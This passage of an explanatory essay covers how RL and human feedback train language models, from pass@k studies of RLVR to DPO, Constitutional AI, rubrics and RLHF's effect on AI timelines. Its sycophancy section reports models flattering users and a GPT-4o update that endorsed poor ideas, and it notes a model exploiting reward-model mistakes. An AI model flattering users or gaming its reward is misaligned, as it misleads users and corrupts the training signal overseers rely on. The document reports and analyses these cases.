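OpenAI's models could provide a similar comparison. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in 2025 that o1 and o3 share a base with GPT-4o, and that OpenAI hadn't widely released a new frontier model from a successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o. If GPT-5 also used that base, almost all the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from later training and longer reasoning. But OpenAI's system cards for o1 and GPT-5 don't name a base model, and models described as sharing a base could still differ by a good deal of extra pretraining. The claim is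 plausible but too uncertain to count as evidence, whereas DeepSeek's published numbers support the same point.

### Does RL create ability or only make it reliable?

If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts before RL and 80% afterwards, RL may only have made it more likely to give a solution it could already produce. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

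The RL models scored higher when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters outscored its RL version by about 9% when each had 128 attempts per question. In a separate training run, the average score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

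A made-up test of ten problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves each problem on 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves eight of the problems on 80% of attempts and never solves the other two. For a problem with success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
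| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

RL has made this model far more useful and slightly narrower. Yue and colleagues found that the base model could also solve almost all the AIME problems that the RL model solved. They also found that, under the base model, the RL model's answers were about as probable as the answers the base model was most likely to write. This second test is weak because it covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

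The result didn't depend on the choice of algorithm. Six popular RL methods, including GRPO, all had average scores more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling more answers per problem in training helped slightly. Making the RL model's answers more varied at test time also helped but didn't close the gap.

Other evidence also suggests that much of the behaviour comes from pretraining. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked words associated with checking and reconsidering in a 32-billion-parameter model. These words appeared in its AIME answers before RL began, and RL made them more common. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 easy word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5% of them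 on average in one attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. It had originally failed when always choosing the most probable next token, so those failures didn't show that it was unable to solve the problems. The study attributes most of the gain from short RL to better formatting, but also finds a modest improvement in reasoning after longer training.

### What pass@k can't show

When k is large, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 12% chance of hitting the right one in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 of these, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts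 were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Their programming results followed the same pattern, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the whole result, but six AIME problems are too few to rule out a sizeable effect on that test.

Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Given enough attempts, even random typing would produce a correct proof, so "the base model could already do it" has no meaning without a limit on attempts.

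The measure is also useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A programmer with a full set of tests can run 256 candidate programs and keep the one that passes, but a patient given 256 diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off. In most uses, raising the success rate from 5% to 80% is in practice an increase in ability. The dispute still matters for forecasting, because a method that only makes existing solutions more reliable will stop helping once they are reliable.

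*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the total number of solvable problems didn't rise because the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Limiting training to problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved easily could lower it. GRPO's basic formula provides no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so the gain must depend on a different update or on correct answers that turned up later.

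This suggests that the narrowing Yue and colleagues saw comes partly from training too long on problems the model already solves reliably, rather than from a fixed limit on what it can learn through RL.

### Longer training, curricula and checked reasoning

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 project at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It periodically replaced the reference copy in the drift penalty with the latest model, so that the penalty wouldn't hold back further training. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. In principle, this is the best reply to Yue and colleagues, because the extra ability came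 from RL. However, the starting model had been distilled from R1, so it had already learned a lot from a model trained with RL.

Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, objected that checking only the final answer is too lenient. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, with a language model judging the reasoning. By that standard, an RL model stayed ahead of its base on AIME even at large k. They argue that base models often reach the right number through bad reasoning, while RL makes sound reasoning more common because sound reasoning is more likely to earn the reward. Yue and colleagues' reading by hand suggests otherwise, but it covered far fewer problems. Wen and colleagues' result depends on how well one language model can find mistakes in another's mathematics.

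Cai and colleagues trained five models with a curriculum. For each model, they sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability, fine-tuned it on a few solutions from a stronger teacher, and then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process three times.

On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with the curriculum and fell by 0.5 with ordinary RLVR. Before training, the five models had a combined 538 failures on the test problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. Training with the curriculum reduced the total to 350, as the models solved 226 problems they had previously failed and failed 38 they had previously solved.

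The teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, but the improvement still didn't come from RL alone. Cai and colleagues report results for the base models, ordinary RLVR and the full curriculum, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the RL that followed. Some of the baselines are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt. DeepSeek's older 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 55.5% on the same test in the company's own evaluation. A gap that large probably comes from the test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, and some of the curriculum's gain may come from learning to cope with them.

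Standard RLVR raised pass@256 on all three tests for one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. It lowered the score on all three for Llama 3.1. Whether RL widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend on the starting model, the training problems and the length of training. I think the evidence supports the view that standard RLVR mostly helps a model more reliably find solutions it could already reach, and that it can add some new ones when the problems are well chosen.

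### Can imitation do the same job?

A developer could skip RL and fine-tune a model on worked solutions. But solutions written by people, such as those in textbooks, present the finished argument and leave out the false starts. A model trained on them learns what a correct proof looks like but sees few examples of noticing a mistake and going back.

Long solutions from a reasoning model work much better as training data. While building R1, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, around 600,000 of them on reasoning tasks, and fine-tuned smaller models on all of them. It also applied RL directly to one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps.

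| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1, no RL | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation performed much better. Yue and colleagues found that it also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k at every k they tested, so the student gained solutions that its base model didn't produce. Distillation can work with very little data. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 solutions from one of Google's reasoning models, and it beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on contest mathematics.

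A particular model therefore doesn't need RL to reason well. But those 800,000 examples came from a teacher about twenty times the size of the student that had itself been trained with RL, so distillation still depended on RL. Distillation also has trouble producing a model better than the best existing teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going further would probably require stronger base models and more RL.

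The teacher could instead come from the base model itself. Let the base model write many answers, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on them, and repeat. Zelikman and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called STaR, in 2022. It looks like imitation, but it is very close to RL. When rewards are 0 or 1, the direction that most increases the expected reward J is

∇J = E[r ∇ log π(y)]

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, and E means the average over the model's own answers. Wrong answers have r = 0 and drop out. What remains is the ordinary fine-tuning step on the correct ones. GRPO adds a comparison with the group's average, which also pushes wrong answers down, and it draws fresh answers at every step instead of once per round.

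Filtered imitation might well have produced reasoning models without GRPO and similar RL algorithms, though probably less efficiently. But filtered imitation is itself a simple form of RL if the term covers any learning from reward by trial and error, as it does in the earlier comparisons with game-playing systems.

### Better sampling and evolution strategies

If RL mostly shifts probability towards answers that a base model can already write, a better way of choosing answers might do the same without further training. In 2025, Karan and Du proposed sampling whole answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for the answer and α is greater than 1, so likely answers become much more likely.

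Sharpening whole answers differs from the usual method of sharpening each token separately. Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. The first has a probability of 60%, spread over ten answers of 6% each. The second has a probability of 40% and leads to a single answer. Sharpening only the choice of beginning with α = 4 compares 0.6^4 with 0.4^4 and picks the first beginning 84% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares 10 × 0.06^4 with 0.4^4 and picks the second more than 99% of the time. A model can't list every possible answer, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version.

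Karan and Du's method nearly matched GRPO on contest mathematics and did better on a programming test, with no reward, checker or training data. The programming result is less impressive because the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Over repeated samples, the method's answers also varied more than GRPO's. However, it has to generate several times as many tokens for each answer, every time somebody uses the model. The experiments used fairly small models and short solutions. The results support the view that much of the gain from a modest amount of RL was already present in the base model, but they don't show that sampling alone could take a base model to R1's level.

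Evolution strategies do change the weights, but they don't work out which tokens to make more probable. The program makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes ε_i to each copy's weights θ, and measures each copy's reward R_i. It then moves the original towards the changes that did well:

θ ← θ + (η/n) Σ_{i=1..n} R_i ε_i

with n copies and a step size η. Researchers had long assumed this would fail for billions of weights, because random changes explore so many directions poorly. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that only 30 copies per step were enough to fine-tune whole language models of up to several billion parameters, and that the method beat GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle. It may work because a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment, and many different adjustments would do.

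This is more a substitute for GRPO than for RL. The evolved model still learns by trial from a reward, so it needs the same problems and automatic checks. Of these alternatives, only sampling needs no reward.

### Formal proof and long tasks

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's RL because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. A final number is easy to compare with the right one, but a proof can fail at any line. One solution is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. A model then can't earn the reward with a lucky guess or bad reasoning, which removes the main objections to pass@k.

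Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning. People have written only a few hundred thousand proofs in Lean, so imitation was less useful than in ordinary mathematics. DeepMind used these proofs for a first stage of training. A language model then translated about a million ordinary problems into tens of millions of formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove, training on its successes. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning during the test by practising on variations of the problem it had to solve.

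At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

AlphaProof is better evidence than R1 that RL can produce what imitation can't easily supply. The formal statements came without proofs, so the system had no proof to copy until it found one. This still doesn't prove that RL is necessary, because a developer could also have run a search with the first-stage model and fine-tuned it on the results, although that would again be a simple form of RL.

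Examples are also scarce for long computer tasks, such as repairing a large program or carrying out a research project. The web contains plenty of finished code but few records of the hundreds of commands, searches and mistakes behind it. Yue and colleagues say the lack of such extended interaction may explain why RL added so little in their experiments.

On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and new ability also becomes less clear. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a failure at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is around 0.02%. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no practical amount of sampling would have produced a completed task.

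By the same arithmetic, RL can't start alone on such tasks. If one attempt in a million succeeds, almost every group of eight contains only failures. Developers have to begin with shorter tasks, give partial credit, or first fine-tune on demonstrations. They also need a way to check the final result, and each attempt may take an hour of computing to produce a single reward. For long tasks, some form of learning by trial seems likely to be necessary in practice, because demonstrations are scarce and sampling doesn't scale, but no controlled comparison at the frontier has tested this.

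### How much RL costs and what it buys

R1-Zero's training was cheap. It ran on 512 NVIDIA H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, which comes to $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3's pretraining had taken about 2.7 million chip-hours, so the RL cost under 4% as much, not counting failed experiments and the cost of preparing the problems. Training R1 took another 41,000 chip-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

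RL's share of training compute has grown since. DeepSeek reported in late 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining. These figures come from the developers, who define the stages differently, and the largest laboratories publish no comparable numbers for their newest models.

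RL gets very little information from each unit of compute. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, while RLVR provides one yes or no for an answer of up to 32,768 tokens. DeepSeek's RL run on Qwen2.5-32B used 512 answers per step for more than 10,000 steps, or over 5 million answers. Their rewards for correctness would fit in less than a megabyte. Such a large difference from so little information is another reason to think that the base model already had most of the ability. The argument isn't conclusive, because AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play in a similar number of games, although its search gave it much more guidance than the final results alone.

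RL improves models partly by teaching them to make use of longer answers, and the philosopher Toby Ord has tried to separate this gain from better reasoning at a given length. Longer answers add to the cost of every use. If a model writes ten times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs at least ten times as much to generate, however cheap the training was.

In 2025, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts for o1 that raising a score from about 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times as much thinking, or roughly 10,000 times as much RL training. By this estimate, a tenfold increase in RL training raised the score half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking. The charts had few points and no absolute units. They also described one early system, and better methods may have improved the rate since then.

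If the rate still held, developers would already have most of the gains they can get by shifting money to RL. Raising RL compute from 4% of pretraining compute to 100% is a 25-fold increase, which covers about a third of that 10,000-fold increase on a logarithmic scale. A developer can do this in a year or two by moving money between training stages. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total budget. If the budget grows fivefold a year, another 100-fold increase would take nearly three years.

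## Is human feedback necessary?

R1-Zero learned mathematics from answers that a program could check. Nobody can write a comparable check for a cover letter or for advice to a worried parent, so developers have used people's opinions as the reward for such requests. RLHF, the best-known way to do this, combines example answers, human comparisons and reinforcement learning. Researchers have since tried to remove each of these three parts.

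### The three steps

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict their choices.
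3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and RL made high-scoring answers more probable.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

where r_w is its score for the answer the contractor preferred and r_l its score for the other one. The term σ(r_w − r_l) is the predicted chance of that preference from the opening section, a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.5 and the other answer 2. It then puts the chance of the contractor's actual choice at only 18%, and the loss is 1.70. If gradient descent moves the scores to 1.8 and 1.2, the chance rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.44.

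In the third step, the language model trains on the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model now gives answer y for prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability it gave before RL, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and RL has made an answer 1,000 times as probable as before, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69. If that answer scores 3, the penalty reduces its score to 2.31, so it ranks below an answer that scores 2.5 and is as probable as before.

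The penalty is there because the reward model can be wrong. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with each other. A reward model can be far less accurate on text unlike anything the contractors ranked, and RL is good at finding answers that score highly but that people don't like.

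### More usable or more capable?

Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but it was much easier to use. Given a French prompt for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the full-size GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while the full-size InstructGPT started the story.

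At equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples, chosen through a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best one. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT won 73% of the time against a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' examples. This last result comes closest to isolating the effect of human comparisons and RL, which the estimate by Davidson and colleagues didn't separate from imitation. The RL run used 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, which is more than Davidson and colleagues' figure for InstructGPT's post-training but still very little.

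OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tests capability more directly. On the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more, rising from 58.3% to 71.7% on one chemistry exam and falling from 90.0% to 76.7% on a microeconomics exam, but many of the exams are short. On the AMC 12, a school mathematics contest with 25 questions, a 12-point rise is a difference of three questions.

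The test setup helped the base model. Every prompt included solved questions in the exam's format, which showed the model what kind of answer to give. OpenAI left out the essay questions because its way of asking them would have favoured the model trained to follow instructions. The result is good evidence that RLHF added little knowledge, but a student using both models would have noticed a large difference between them.

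RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It also made the model's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, much worse. Before post-training, answers to which GPT-4 gave an 80% probability were right about 80% of the time.

Later developers have published results from before and after preference training. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 in 2024 by fine-tuning a Llama model on examples and then training it on preferences. DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last stage of R1's training, together with more RL on reasoning.

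| Test | Tülu 3 8B, examples only | Tülu 3 8B, after preferences | R1, before last stage | R1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH for Tülu 3, AIME 2024 for R1) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval (obeying explicit constraints) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference of an AI judge) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The biggest gains are on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model chooses the better answer. R1's general knowledge didn't change. Some of R1's gain may come from being trained to meet a standard similar to the benchmark's, because DeepSeek's reward model also learned from a language model's choices between answers. Tülu 3's ten-point rise in mathematics suggests that preference training affects more than style. But the preferred answers in its data often came from stronger models, so the training may also have taught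 it some mathematics.

### Preferences without reinforcement learning

The RL step was the first to go. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result about the penalised reward in the third step. For a given reward r, the model that maximises it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which isn't feasible. Solving for the reward, however, gives

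r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. This leaves a loss that involves no separate reward model:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. A developer can reduce this loss by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l. The difference inside σ is then 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, so the model now implies a two-thirds chance that a person prefers y_w.

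The method, called DPO, did well in its first tests. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the RL algorithm behind InstructGPT. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters. For dialogue, they couldn't find a PPO model that beat its own base model, so PPO was a weak baseline there.

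DPO also has a flaw. Its loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. If the preferred answer becomes half as probable and the rejected answer an eighth as probable, the difference is again 0.5 × ln 4 and the loss is the same as before. The lost probability goes to other answers, which nobody has compared. More generally, *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that no theory guarantees a higher reward when DPO's loss falls. In RLHF, by contrast, the model keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model scores them.

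*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies suggesting that methods that train on fresh answers often outperform those that use a fixed dataset. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that either RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on what the reward model and the language model can each represent. It also constructs a case in which the reward is sparse (roughly, only a few features of an answer matter) and RLHF needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO.

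In 2024, Meta used DPO instead of PPO for the Llama 3.1 models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. It repeated the process over six rounds, with new human comparisons of the latest models' answers, which avoids much of the problem of training on a fixed file of comparisons. Meta also used a reward model to choose the best of several sampled answers for fine-tuning, a form of filtered imitation that is close to RL. Llama 3.1 therefore shows that a very large model can do without PPO, although it still learned from a great many human preferences.

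### A thousand examples, or three

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues at Meta also trained a model, LIMA, without human comparisons of answers. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. On 300 test prompts, raters found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little more training to learn the format of a good answer.

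GPT-4 still won outright on 57% of the prompts. LIMA was also less dependable than a commercial product, and gave a safe response to only 80% of a small set of sensitive requests. Raters' approval can also overstate a model's ability. In the same year, Gudibande and colleagues trained small models to imitate ChatGPT. Raters scored about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the models had hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT on tests of factual knowledge.

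LIMA still relied partly on human preferences. Three quarters of its examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers picked Stack Exchange answers that readers had upvoted, and an upvote is a rough sort of human comparison.

Imitation can weaken other abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared fine-tuning on worked solutions with RL for training in mathematics, using no human feedback. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it essentially unchanged. If the same holds for training on preferences, replacing RLHF with imitation could do more harm than the win rates show, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

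Lin and colleagues went further in 2023 and did no post-training. They compared Llama 2's base model token by token with its chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF. At about 78% of positions, the chat model's token was also the one the base model ranked first, and at 92% it was among the base model's top three. Most of the differences were in stylistic words, such as greetings, transitions and safety warnings. Their method, URIAL, puts a short description of a good assistant and three example conversations before every request. On their own test, with GPT-4 as judge, the 70-billion-parameter base model using URIAL scored about as well as its RLHF version.

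That result hasn't held up on harder tests. Zhao and colleagues found in 2024 that URIAL scored lower than ordinary fine-tuned models on two standard chatbot benchmarks, and that adding more examples to the prompt didn't close the gap. A count of matching tokens also understates the effect of training. If 8% of tokens differ noticeably, a 300-token answer has about 24 of them, and changing one of those can turn a refusal into instructions for making a weapon.

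Lin and colleagues carefully wrote the three conversations in URIAL. These contain very little human judgement compared with InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts, but they are enough to turn a base model into a passable but not competitive assistant.

### Replacing the human judge

A developer can also have a model make the comparisons instead of people. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which has two stages. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the revisions. In the second, the model writes two answers to a request, and an AI judge chooses the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to train the model with ordinary RL.

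Anthropic's contractors rated the resulting model less harmful than a model trained with human feedback on harmlessness, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its refusals. But the AI judge provided only the harmlessness comparisons, about 183,000 of them. People provided another 135,000 comparisons, on helpfulness, and wrote the principles. The first stage also started from a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF to be helpful.

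In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested a fuller replacement, using AI comparisons in place of human ones. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for RLHF, and the two methods tied when compared directly. For harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the answers harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. At least on these tasks, an AI judge could fully replace new human comparisons.

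AI feedback still depends on how the judging model was trained. DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and it had earlier trained V3 on preference data. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them led the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Dromedary, a 2023 model by Zhiqing Sun and colleagues, is the cleanest attempt to avoid human feedback inherited from other models. They gave a Llama base model 16 written principles and five worked examples of applying them. The model then answered a large set of prompts, most of which it had written itself, and they fine-tuned it on those answers. People contributed fewer than 300 lines of text, and no model trained with RLHF was involved. Dromedary beat text-davinci-003 on several benchmarks but fell short of ChatGPT.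 A usable assistant could therefore be built without human comparisons, whether direct or inherited. It remains unclear whether an assistant as good as the best would need them, because Dromedary's base model was also weaker than ChatGPT's.

Rubrics specify the human standard in more detail than principles do. GPT-4's developers used an early form of rubric in safety training. A copy of GPT-4 used a rubric written by people to classify each answer, for instance as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. The class determined part of the reward. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the model being trained earned rewards for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones.

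Newer rubrics contain many small criteria, each worth points. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets the first and third criteria gets 6 points out of 8, a reward of 0.75. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 such criteria, which 262 physicians helped write. That same year, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics from reference answers and used the rubrics as rewards. A small model trained this way scored almost 30% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's single overall mark.

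Rubrics work best when experts can say in advance what a good answer contains. They are less useful for judging jokes. A model can also learn to satisfy every criterion in a medical rubric with an answer that no doctor would give. Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 use rubrics to judge its own answers on open-ended tasks, but it first used preference datasets to train the model as a judge, and people wrote some of the rubrics.

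In all of these methods, somebody decides what a good answer is and conveys it through examples, principles, criteria or votes. A base model can't make that decision, because it has learned to continue rude texts as well as helpful ones. An assistant that is supposed to suit people therefore needs some human judgement, almost by definition, but it doesn't need tens of thousands of pairwise comparisons. It is less clear whether a laboratory could match the best products of 2026 if no human comparisons were used to train its models or any earlier models they learned from, and nobody has published a serious attempt.

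### When people prefer flattery

Human approval is also an imperfect guide to good answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their approval can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a large set of human comparisons and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

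OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it praise poor ideas and endorse users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

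A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer earns 2.0 from the main reward and 0.2 from predicted thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer earns 1.5 and 0.9. If the ratings count for half, the honest answer scores higher, at 2.10 to 1.95. If they count in full, the flattering answer scores higher, at 2.4 to 2.2, and RL then pushes the model towards flattery on every such request.

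OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked good. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. So the warning also came from human judgement, but from people considering the model's behaviour in general rather than rating one pleasant answer at a time. Later in 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that users rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality.

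Removing human feedback wouldn't necessarily eliminate sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in a model before its RL began, presumably because people often agree with each other in its training text. An AI judge can pick up the same preference for agreement. But sycophancy weakens the case that more human feedback is always better, and gives developers a reason to prefer checkable rewards, rubrics or trained raters where they are available.

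### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Human feedback could also have mattered by speeding up progress. Some AI safety researchers worry that it did, because several of their colleagues developed RLHF to make models safer and it then helped to make a very popular product. Paul Christiano, one of its main inventors, defended the work in January 2023. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially at the time, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. As an inventor he had a stake in the answer, but he also knew the details better than most of his critics.

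One commenter replied that ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it had added about $10 billion of investment in AI. He credited most of this to RLHF, which he saw as nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal. He thought ChatGPT surprised people because they had underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realized this from GPT-4 anyway.

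Christiano and the commenter were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. The commenter put all investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano found that plausible and guessed that this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the commenter expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI.

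The delay formula from the opening section gives a similar answer to Christiano's. If compute grows fivefold a year and the extra money permanently raises it by 2 to 5%, the gain in time is ln 1.02/ln 5 to ln 1.05/ln 5 years, or about 4 to 11 days. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the gain is about 8 to 19 days.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the London AI company Conjecture replies that even a small early step can have large consequences later, because progress is exponential for a long time. On a steady exponential curve, however, a one-off increase of 5% makes every later milestone arrive the same 11 days earlier, even though the gap in capability grows. Conjecture has a stronger point about what happens if every safety researcher reasons as Christiano did, since twenty separate increases of 5% would add up to about seven months.

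The answer is very different if ChatGPT changed the growth rate of compute. Suppose compute grew fivefold a year with ChatGPT and would have grown fourfold without it. Without ChatGPT, compute would then have taken almost three and a half years to reach the level it reached in three, a delay of nearly six months. The dispute depends mainly on whether ChatGPT changed the growth rate, and neither side had data on that in early 2023.

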